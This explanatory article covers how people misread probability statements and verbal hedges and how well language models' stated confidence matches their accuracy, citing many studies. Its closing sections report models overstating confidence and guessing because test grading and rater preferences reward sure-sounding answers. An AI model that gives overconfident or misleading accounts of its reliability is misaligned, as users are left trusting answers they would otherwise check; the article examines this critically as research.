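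Misunderstanding a percentage's reference class can affect how patients feel about a drug. *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* (Gigerenzer and Galesic, 2012) describes a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant carried a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, and they became less anxious about the drug when he instead told them how many patients in ten would have a problem.

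Gigerenzer and Galesic put the same statement to 190 people in Berlin. Among those aged 18 to 35, 78% of the more numerate and 65% of the less numerate understood that it referred to patients. Among those aged 60 to 77, the figures were 38% and 33%, and a third of this older group thought it referred to sexual encounters. Numeracy made less difference than age, which again suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

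### "85% confident" of what?

AI assistants have the same problem, with even more possible readings. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues held hour-long interviews in March 2025 with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The participants looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%", and explained what they thought the labels meant.

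They agreed that they wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but not on what confidence meant. Suppose the answer contained 20 statements about the medicine. The main readings would lead to quite different expectations:

| Reading of "85% confident" | What the user expects | What the user might sensibly do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong | Check if a mistake would be costly |
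| The share of the answer that is right | 3 of the 20 statements are wrong | Look for the wrong ones |
| The share that comes from the cited source | 17 of the 20 statements match the source | Find out whether the source is any good |
| Proof that the assistant has checked | Somebody has already done the work | Nothing |

Two of these misreadings resemble the mistakes people make about rain forecasts. Reading 85% as the share of the answer that is right is like expecting rain over 30% of the area, because both treat a probability as a proportion. Some participants also thought confidence measured how much sources agreed, much as people in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that 30% of meteorologists expected it.

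The last row of the table is the most worrying. One participant said that if the chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This participant took the figure as a reason not to check, when it should have helped them decide whether to check. As Warren and colleagues point out, someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check too little.

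Several participants switched between interpretations of the percentage during a single interview, so it is less likely that each user has a fixed definition that a designer could discover and adopt. Users may instead make one up when asked, as the people with umbrellas may have done.

Eight interviews can show that these readings exist and suggest what a larger survey should ask about, but they can't show how common each reading is. One of the eight participants described confidence as proof of checking. Even if the eight had been a random sample, the share of all users who think so could be anywhere from under 1% to just over half. There may well be other readings that no participant mentioned, since about one in six random samples of eight would miss a reading held by one user in five.

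One of the mock-ups may also have led people to connect confidence with sources, because it contained a pop-up explaining that the rating was based on their quality. In a later experiment with 5,151 people, the team measured how confidence labels affected opinions of a chatbot, but didn't ask what participants thought the labels meant.

### Rewriting the percentage

An assistant can rule out most of these readings by naming the claim and the reference class. For the traveller's question, "I'm 85% confident" might become:

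> You probably don't need a visa for this trip. There is an 85% chance that you don't need one and a 15% chance that you do. About 85 of every 100 visa answers I give with this much confidence turn out to be right. I haven't checked the embassy's website.

The second sentence attaches the figure to one claim, so it can't mean that 85% of a longer answer is right. The difference is large. If an answer contains 20 statements and each has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is

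$$0.85^{20} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. For the whole answer to have an 85% chance of being free of errors, each statement would need to be about 99.2% certain. In practice errors tend to come together, for example when several statements rest on the same outdated rule, so the chance of a completely correct answer would be higher than 4%. But a reader who sees one percentage under a page of advice can't tell which of these quantities it describes.

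Some parts of the rewrite have better evidence than others. Joslyn's third experiment supports giving the chance of being wrong as well as the chance of being right. The sentence about 100 answers follows Gigerenzer and colleagues, who suggested telling the public that it rains "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction", but their survey didn't test that wording. Juanchich and Sirota report that earlier attempts to correct misreadings with new formats and explanations helped only slightly, if at all. The sentence about the embassy addresses a misunderstanding that only one interviewee expressed, but it adds little length and, if true, is useful to everybody.

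Including all of this makes the answer long. If an assistant has room for only one addition, it should probably say which claim the percentage refers to, since that takes a few words and doesn't depend on any records. The statement about 100 visa answers is honest only if someone has kept count.

### Finding a reference class for one answer

No two days have the same weather, so even "days like tomorrow" requires a decision about which days count as alike. Forecasters solve this by grouping all the days on which they forecast 30%. The event is the same each time, so after a few years they have hundreds of cases to count.

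For an AI answer, there are many possible groups, and they can give conflicting results. Go back to the traveller's tram question, where checking was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 25%. Suppose that somebody has marked 1,000 of the assistant's past answers, all given at "85%":

| Reference class | Answers | Right | Chance of error | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers at 85% | 1,000 | 850 | 15% | No |
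| Those about public transport | 100 | 60 | 40% | Yes |
| Those about trams in this city | 10 | 9 | 10% | No |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but the advice to the traveller changes with each row. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the question more closely but contains fewer cases. If 9 out of 10 answers were right, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which is too wide a range to decide whether the traveller should check. The class of public transport answers may be the best compromise here, but no rule guarantees it.

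Weather services have a milder version of this problem, because a forecaster's 30% might be more reliable in winter than in summer. They can split the record by season and still have plenty of days in each part. But a question to an assistant may combine a nationality, a destination, a date and a medical condition that nobody has put together before. When a developer releases a new model, the old record also describes a different system. The developer's own test questions may not resemble what people ask.

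One way to avoid the problem is to deny that a probability needs a reference class. In a definition that Gigerenzer and colleagues quote, Murphy and Winkler treated a 30% forecast as a statement about a unique situation, meaning that the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rained. An assistant's 85% could likewise express a degree of belief only about one visa. This meaning is coherent, but nobody can tell from one answer whether the belief deserves any weight. To judge that, someone has to collect other answers, and choosing which ones to collect means choosing a reference class.

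Some confidence figures have a reference class, but not one that tells the user how likely the answer is to be right. When an assistant reports 90% because nine of its ten replies matched, the figure refers to those replies, much as a raw rain forecast may refer to a set of simulations. The assistant can accurately say "nine of my ten attempts gave this answer", but saying "90% of such answers are right" would require a separate comparison with the truth.

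## Should an assistant use words, numbers or both?

When an assistant writes "probably", readers take the word to mean different things, and the writer rarely finds out. Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, describes the result as "an illusion of communication". Even so, people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words because words feel more natural, Budescu (2016) says in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. A percentage has a definite meaning only when it comes with a claim and a reference class.

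Based on the evidence, an assistant should usually give a number when a decision depends on how likely something is, and add a word for readers who only want the gist. But the case for using words alone is stronger than it first looks, and numbers have some of the same faults as words.

### How far apart readers are

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK to put a number on five phrases from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

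| Phrase | Median reading | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 5% | 17 points | 0% and 95% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 12 points | 0% and 80% |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 12 points | 2% and 100% |
| Likely | 70% | 11 points | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 95% | 12 points | 20% and 100% |

The medians are sensible, but individual answers vary widely. The extremes probably exaggerate the disagreement, since anyone who reads "exceptionally unlikely" as 95% may have misread the question. The standard deviation is a better guide to the spread. If the readings of "likely" followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would fall between 58% and 81%.

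Even that middle range is wide enough to change what people do. Suppose an assistant tells two travellers that a tram is "likely" to be the right one. As in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 25%. One traveller reads "likely" as 81%, sees a 19% risk and gets on without checking. The other reads it as 58%, sees a 42% risk and checks.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement in an earlier study, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker used one of 14 phrases, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. The statements concerned things like whether someone's boss had two pets, so that participants' own knowledge wouldn't affect their answers. Individual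 answers varied, but the most common answer rose steadily from the weakest phrase to the strongest. Readers can therefore rely on the order of an assistant's hedges more than on the probability each one suggests. Nearly everyone reads "very likely" as more probable than "likely", which helps with discrimination, but neither phrase gives readers a common figure that they could check for calibration.

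"Possible" is the worst of the common phrases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a split in older research between people who took it to mean a chance near zero and people who took it to mean one near 50%. Both readings are reasonable, since anything with a chance above zero is possible.

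Experience doesn't necessarily correct these differences. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person is mostly consistent in how they interpret words like "likely". One person may always take it to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%, and neither has much reason to suspect that other people interpret it differently.

### The same word for a shower and a hurricane

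People also tend to read the same phrase as more probable when the outcome is worse, which researchers call the severity effect. Ripberger and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical person who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% but a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a "possible" diagnosis of deafness was more probable than a "possible" diagnosis of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

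One explanation is that people suspect the speaker of being polite. The psychologist Juanchich (2024) gives the example "Maybe this is a mistake". You would take this to mean about a 50% chance of a mistake if you think the speaker is unsure, but 80–100% if you think they are trying to be nice. Similarly, a doctor who says that deafness is "possible" might be breaking bad news gently.

If an assistant tells a worried user that a mole is "possibly" cancerous and means a 5% chance, the user may think the assistant is being tactful and conclude that the real chance is much higher. Ulmer and colleagues think people may well attribute such social motives to language models. The phrase "about a 5% chance" is less open to that misreading.

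Words also direct attention, some to the chance that a thing will happen and others to the chance that it won't. A hurricane that is "unlikely to hit" a town is also "likely to miss" it, but the first wording makes people think about a strike and the second about an escape.

Teigen (2025) describes an early demonstration with two oil forecasts. Forecaster A said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20 in October, and forecaster B said it was "not quite certain" that it would. Two-thirds of the people in one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. A second group learned that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them said A had been more right. They favoured the forecaster who seemed to have the lower probability in mind because "possible" emphasised that the price might reach $20.

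The direction of a phrase can change decisions too. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, described a medical treatment in two ways. Almost three times as many people endorsed it when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its effect was "quite uncertain", according to a summary by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*. A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Two advisers who agree on the odds could therefore steer people toward different decisions without intending to.

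If there's a 15% chance that the traveller needs a visa, an assistant could say "you probably don't need one" or "there's some chance you need one". The traveller seems more likely to check the embassy's website after reading the second.

Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Bodenberger and Thommes cite experiments in which people treated even low percentages as pointing towards the event. Ripberger and colleagues report that people may think a forecast of a 70% chance of sun is more accurate than one of a 30% chance of rain, though the two are equivalent if it must either rain or be sunny. Stating both chances, as the rewritten visa answer does, at least draws attention to both outcomes. The evidence on severity and direction is weaker than the evidence on variation between readers. Ripberger and colleagues rated the studies of both effects low in quality on average and called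 for more research.

### Reading the word correctly may not be enough

Someone who reads "likely" as the writer intended may still act differently from someone who sees the number. Bodenberger and Thommes tested this with 200 people in the UK, who each drew lottery tickets that paid 200 pence if they won and nothing if they lost. The researchers gave 51 people the chance of winning as a percentage and gave it in words to the other 149, who also interpreted the phrases.

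Participants then named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket. A computer made a random offer, and if the offer was above that price, the participant sold the ticket for the amount offered. Naming a false price could only make them miss a good deal or accept a bad one, so the prices should reflect what the tickets were worth to them.

| Chance of winning | Average value of ticket | Price when told a number | Price when told in words |
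|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | 198p | 173p | 163p |

At chances of 50% and above, people who saw words asked for 10 to 13 pence less than people who saw numbers, but these differences were significant only by a lenient test. Another comparison included only people whose own reading of a phrase was close to the intended number. Those who took "likely" to mean 75–80% asked for about 23 pence less than similar people who saw "75%", and the gap at 50% was about 14 pence. Both of these differences were significant at the usual 5% level.

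Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown odds. A person who thinks "likely" means 75% can't be sure that the writer meant 75%, and so values the ticket less. If the same happens with AI answers, people may underuse good answers that an assistant calls "likely". But pricing a lottery ticket is different from using advice, and words didn't always lead to worse choices. For tickets with a 50% chance of winning, words brought the average price closer to what the ticket was worth.

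### The case for words

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that hedges suit conversation better than numbers. People don't usually ask for a confidence score when they ask a question, and a friend who answered "72%" when asked whether the bakery was still open would seem odd. "Probably" fits into the sentence and takes no extra time to read. Ulmer and colleagues add that people can find needless precision pedantic.

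A deeper argument for words is that people can rarely calculate an exact probability for what they say, as Ulmer and colleagues point out. A vague word lets them give a rough idea without pretending to be exact, while a number can imply precision that nobody has, especially when it comes from a machine. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that readers may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. An assistant that says "87.3%" could therefore seem more expert because of a meaningless decimal place. Some readers also struggle with numbers. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, people trusted percentages slightly less than labels such as "high confidence".

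These are good reasons to avoid false precision, but an assistant can do that and still use numbers. Readers treat multiples of five as approximate, so "about 85%" implies much less precision than "87.3%". A range such as "70–90%" can express even more doubt. "Probably" doesn't separate how likely the claim is from how sure the speaker is of that likelihood. A range shows the first by its position and the second by its width.

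Studies have repeatedly found that people prefer to give uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers, although the preference varies with the subject. Bodenberger and Thommes suggest that one reason speakers prefer words is that a vague forecast makes it easier to keep their credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Protecting the speaker's credibility in this way doesn't help a user decide whether to check an assistant's answer.

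From 2004 to 2011, Barnes, a manager in Canadian intelligence, encouraged his analysts to put numbers beside the phrases in their reports, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because percentages might look like the result of a scientific calculation. By Barnes's account, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, they got used to the numbers, paid more attention to the judgements behind them and became more open about their uncertainty. This is one unit, described by the manager who wanted the change, but it does show that the objection about false precision can fade with practice.

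### Numbers beside the words

Some organisations have tried to keep the words by defining them numerically. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. But definitions differ between organisations, so a reader who had learned one scale would misread the others. "Likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. For US intelligence agencies it means 55–80%.

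*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest test of the IPCC's scale, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, one of which said that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability that each phrase was meant to convey. One group saw the IPCC's usual format, with the words in the text and their definitions in a separate table. The other group saw the definition next to the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

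With the separate table, people in every sample gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, for both likely and unlikely events. When the range stood beside the phrase, their estimates moved towards the official meaning, they distinguished the phrases better, and speakers of different languages agreed more. The share of estimates consistent with the IPCC's definitions rose, but only from 27% to 40%.

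Part of the problem is how the IPCC defines its terms. Its range for "likely" goes up to 100%, so it includes all of "very likely", which few readers would guess. Budescu also found that the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower and more extreme than in ordinary use. When he moved the boundaries to match ordinary use, consistency among Australian and British participants rose from 26% to about 40%.

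Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They gave 924 volunteers, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind.

| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
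| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, but the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, so they overlap by 53%.

The link and the pop-up had so little effect partly because fewer than half of the people who had them ever used them. Those who did still reached only 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-up. Putting the number in brackets worked because people could see it without doing anything.

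The result is less impressive than it sounds because the people in the brackets group had the answer on the page, so even a perfect score would have shown only that they could copy it. They still missed a third of the overlap, which suggests that their own reading of the word strongly influenced them. The experiment also measured only what people understood, and their decisions might have improved less.

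Other research also supports using words and numbers together. *Communicating uncertain climate futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 reviews, mostly about health, and concluded that numbers work better than verbal descriptions of risk and that a combination may be best. Ripberger and colleagues found that people generally prefer a combination to either format alone. The same researchers report that less numerate people pay more attention to the story around a risk and more numerate people to the number, which is a good reason to keep the word. A range should give both ends, because people interpret "0–33%" more accurately than "less than 33%". *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021), a review of 89 studies, reached the same conclusion about lower and upper bounds.

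### Percentages or frequencies?

An assistant can give a number as a percentage ("15%") or a frequency ("15 in 100"). Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either, and the road-salting experiment likewise found that the choice made no reliable difference to decisions. In one study they cite, frequencies seemed to reduce errors, but most of the benefit disappeared once the percentage version also made clear what the percentage was of. "15 in 100 answers like this one are wrong" may therefore help mainly because readers can see what the 100 are.

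One exception is very rare events. People are particularly prone to misread percentages for these, so "2 in 10,000" may be safer than "0.02%". Another is the "1 in" form, because "1 in 7" can feel more alarming than "15 in 100". Pregnant women who saw a risk in this form thought it was higher than did those who saw it with a larger number on top, even though both groups understood it equally well. An assistant that compares two risks should therefore give both out of the same number, such as "5 in 100" and "2 in 100", because "1 in 20" and "1 in 50" are easier to compare wrongly.

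### When the writer is a language model

An AI model has its own associations between uncertainty phrases and probabilities. Belem and colleagues found that 7 of the 10 models they tested gave phrases probabilities similar to those people gave. But the models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true, and this effect was much larger than in people. Petridis and colleagues later tested 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 11 phrases without attached statements. The models put the phrases in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. Their average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

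Those experiments tested how models interpret hedges, not whether they choose fitting ones for their own answers. Still, a 14-point gap on a single word is a reason for an assistant to give the number as well as the word.

Another approach is to find out how people read the hedges that models write and make the models use them with those meanings. Earlier lists of hedges consisted mostly of stock phrases. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these lists into a table of 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0% to "definite" at 99%. Models also write looser hedges, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I believe it was 1962", and Tao and colleagues built a dataset of these.

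The team had four models write 40,000 hedged statements at five levels of confidence and took a sample of 10,000. Five paid workers rated each statement from 0 to 100. The team identified the workers who had followed the instructions most carefully and kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average for each confidence level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then kept only the statements that still had at least three ratings, which left 1,622 of the 10,000.

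The dataset is useful for research. A small program trained on the ratings could predict the average for a new statement to within about 7 points, while GPT-5 was typically off by about 13. But the dataset isn't good evidence that people agree about hedges, because the team removed most of the disagreement before calculating the averages. If ratings followed a bell curve, a cut at one standard deviation would remove about a third of them, but the team's cut removed three-quarters. Some of the workers whose ratings were removed were surely careless, while others may have read the hedge differently, as ordinary users will. A model that learned to match the averages would choose the right word for a typical reader, but readers who take that word to mean more or less certainty would still misjudge it.

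### One answer in three formats

Suppose someone sends an assistant a photo of a houseplant and asks whether it is safe for their cat. The assistant estimates an 80% chance that the plant is safe, and its estimates are reliable.

| Format | Answer | Reader it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "It's probably safe for your cat." | Someone who is just curious, or will look it up anyway |
| Numbers | "There is about an 80% chance that it's safe for your cat and a 20% chance that it isn't." | Someone who has to weigh the risk |
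| Both | "It's probably safe for your cat (about an 80% chance), but there is about a 20% chance that it isn't." | Someone about whom the assistant knows nothing |

The first answer is fine for someone who doesn't have a cat yet, but poor for an owner whose cat chews everything. Moving the plant to a closed room might be $5 worth of trouble, and treating a poisoned cat might cost $500, so the owner should move the plant if the chance of harm is above 1%. That holds whether the owner reads "probably safe" as 95% or 65%, but the phrase encourages leaving the plant where it is. The 20% chance of harm is much harder to overlook.

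The combined version is a few words longer than the others, but it is the best default because an assistant seldom knows whether it is talking to the curious person or the cat owner. It could use the words-only version when a wrong answer would hardly matter. Nobody has tested these three sentences against each other, so the recommendation is based on the experiments with climate and intelligence reports.

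### One number for several claims

Assistants usually say more than they were asked for. A fuller reply might identify the houseplant as a spider plant, say that spider plants are safe for cats and advise watering the plant once a week. Suppose these claims have an 80%, 99% and 60% chance of being right, respectively.

If the assistant ended this reply with "I'm about 80% confident", the figure would be a fair average for the three claims, but far too low for the claim that spider plants are safe and far too high for the watering advice. The chance that the whole answer is right is also below 80%. It is about 48% if the three claims are independent.

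The cat owner needs to know that most of the doubt is about the photo, which a single percentage doesn't show. There is an 80% chance that the plant is a spider plant and a 99% chance that spider plants are safe for cats, so the chance that both are true is 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%. (The chance that the plant is safe is a little higher, because it might be another harmless species.) Reading more about spider plants would hardly reduce the risk, but taking a better photo or asking at a garden centre could remove most of it.

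Readers may blend the hedges if an assistant puts a different one on every claim. Duan and colleagues cite older work in which people who met several probability phrases in one statement averaged them into a middling probability. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) reports that people who combine two separate verbal forecasts can arrive at a more extreme estimate than they would from two numerical ones. An answer full of "probably", "likely" and "I think" might therefore leave one reader only moderately confident and another nearly certain.

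Researchers have begun to treat the claims separately. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits a response into individual assertions, estimates the model's confidence in each, and matches the hedges to average human readings. For the cat owner, the assistant could use that information more selectively:

> This looks like a spider plant, but I'm only about 80% sure from the photo. Spider plants are safe for cats, but a different plant may not be, so I'd keep it away from your cat until you've confirmed what it is. Watering once a week is a rough guide.

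The assistant gives a percentage only for the claim that the cat's safety depends on. It states the claim it is 99% sure of plainly, and it hedges the watering advice loosely because the owner can touch the soil to check whether it is dry.

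## How well does an assistant's stated confidence match how often it is right?

"I'm only about 80% sure from the photo" helps the cat owner only if answers like it are right about 80% of the time. The model needs an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, such as its word probabilities or how often its repeated answers agree. The assistant then has to put that signal into words that give the reader roughly the right level of confidence. Models usually have a useful signal, but the numbers they state are often much too high, and readers learn little about reliability from an ordinary fluent answer.

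### What gets lost on the way to the reader

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would realise the model was guessing, but a user who asked once would see one date and no sign of doubt.

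*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this internal signal reaches users. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read a model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

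| Model and questions | Discrimination of the model's internal probabilities | Discrimination of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so most of the useful information never reached the readers. They also overestimated how often the answers were right. This is partly a result of the study's design. The team picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, the models got only 50–63% of them right, and participants had no way of knowing that the set was so hard. But general optimism wouldn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since someone can rate every answer too highly and still rate the right ones higher.

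A second experiment, with 179 people, changed the explanations. Each one now described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came in a long version (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one, or a bare statement of about nine words. Readers' confidence rose strongly with the certainty expressed. It also rose with length, and was lowest for the bare statements and highest for the long explanations. The extra words didn't help people judge the answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a negligible difference.

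In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To see what would happen if they were related, the researchers reanalyzed only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on a question where the model's internal probability was low. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation. No reader used an assistant whose wording was consistently dependable, so none had the chance to learn that it was.

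Matched wording didn't improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. The questions were specialised, and participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. With matched wording, they could tell which answers to doubt, but they knew too little about the subject to replace them with better ones. An assistant's doubt is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

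The three models are now several generations old, so the figures in the middle column are out of date. The effect of length is probably less dated, because it concerns readers, who have changed much less.

### Can a model put a number into words?

An assistant could also lose information when it puts a correct figure into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, the 2026 study that found a narrow range of moderate wording, tested this step separately. It gave each model 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. For each estimate, the model chose one phrase from a list for how likely the event was and another for how certain the estimate was. Scores from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger phrases went with higher figures.

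GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its phrases were also close to their published meanings, off by 8 percentage points on average. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no other model scored above 0.40. All the models kept to phrases like "somewhat certain", and giving them the exact figures instead of the raw estimates didn't help.

The narrow wording therefore affects only statements about how firm an estimate is. GPT-5.4 could tell "likely" from "very likely", but not a firm estimate of 55% from a shaky one. Even that criticism may be too harsh, because the estimates typically varied by about 7 percentage points in the test's shakiest cases and by less than 2 in the firmest. Both are precise by everyday standards, so a person might well call both "somewhat certain". The test also supplied the probabilities, so it shows that a recent model can put a given number into suitable words, but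 not whether the model can estimate how likely its own answers are to be right.

### How good are the numbers?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

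Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and mostly stated confidence levels of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was newer than several models that did much better. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation.

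Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score you'd expect from picking answers at random and always stating 25%. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that, because the Brier score also depends on how many questions it gets right. Assistant A in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated at 70% and scored 0.21. But a score of 0.367 does show poor calibration, since stating 50% every time guarantees 0.25.

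Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, understated its confidence on all four kinds of question. Overclaiming is therefore common but not universal, and applying the same correction to every model would make some of them worse.

On much harder questions, however, one model greatly overestimated how often it would be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. After the team removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model solved nine of these, but its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

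| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model resembles assistant C in that its numbers were wrong but its ranking was useful, with a discrimination score of 0.71. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems rated at 75% or more would have found four solutions, a success rate more than three times that of the other 70. But there were only nine successes in total, some of them closely related, so the ranking's true quality could be anywhere from barely better than chance to very good.

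The way the team chose the problems explains some of the overconfidence. If the model's estimates were too high for some problems and too low for others, choosing only those it rated at 50% or more would collect the overestimates and leave out the underestimates. This probably can't account for a gap of 51 percentage points, but the model might look better on problems someone else had picked. It was also predicting whether it would succeed before it tried, which is harder than judging an answer it has already written.

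In the two studies, stated confidence ranged from slightly too low to far too high, depending on the model and the task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found large effects of the prompt and no single best way of asking. How often an answer given with "85%" confidence is right therefore depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the request, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another.

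Developers could fill the gap by publishing results for each new model, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports they checked. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged. Developers can use these cases to check whether a new model makes fewer of the mistakes people notice, but measuring how often its answers are right when it states 85% confidence also requires counting the answers nobody flagged.

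### Why do models overclaim?

Some errors are unavoidable in the first stage of training because some facts can't be worked out from a pattern. A person's name, for example, doesn't reveal their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that the usual tests encourage guessing.

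Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing beats "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with errors in it.

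They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, it should answer only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

With a target of 75%, a mistake loses three points. (The paper lists two, but its formula gives three.) A model that is 80% sure would gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure would lose an average of 0.2. The cost-loss rule applies here too, with "I don't know" as the precaution.

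The mathematics is sound, and it explains why a developer who wants high test scores would end up with a model that guesses. It is less clear how much of the overclaiming it explains, because the argument is about incentives and Kalai and colleagues don't compare models trained under different kinds of grading. It also explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges, since a grader who only compares the chosen option with the answer key has no reason to mark down "B, but I'm not sure".

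Human raters' preferences may explain why assistants leave out hedges. Developers show people several answers to the same question and train the model towards the ones they prefer. If raters like answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but the evidence they cite is of a preference for longer, more detailed explanations. Since length alone makes readers more confident, that preference could mislead users even if no rater favoured bold wording. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer, which will usually support it. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has shown how much each contributes.

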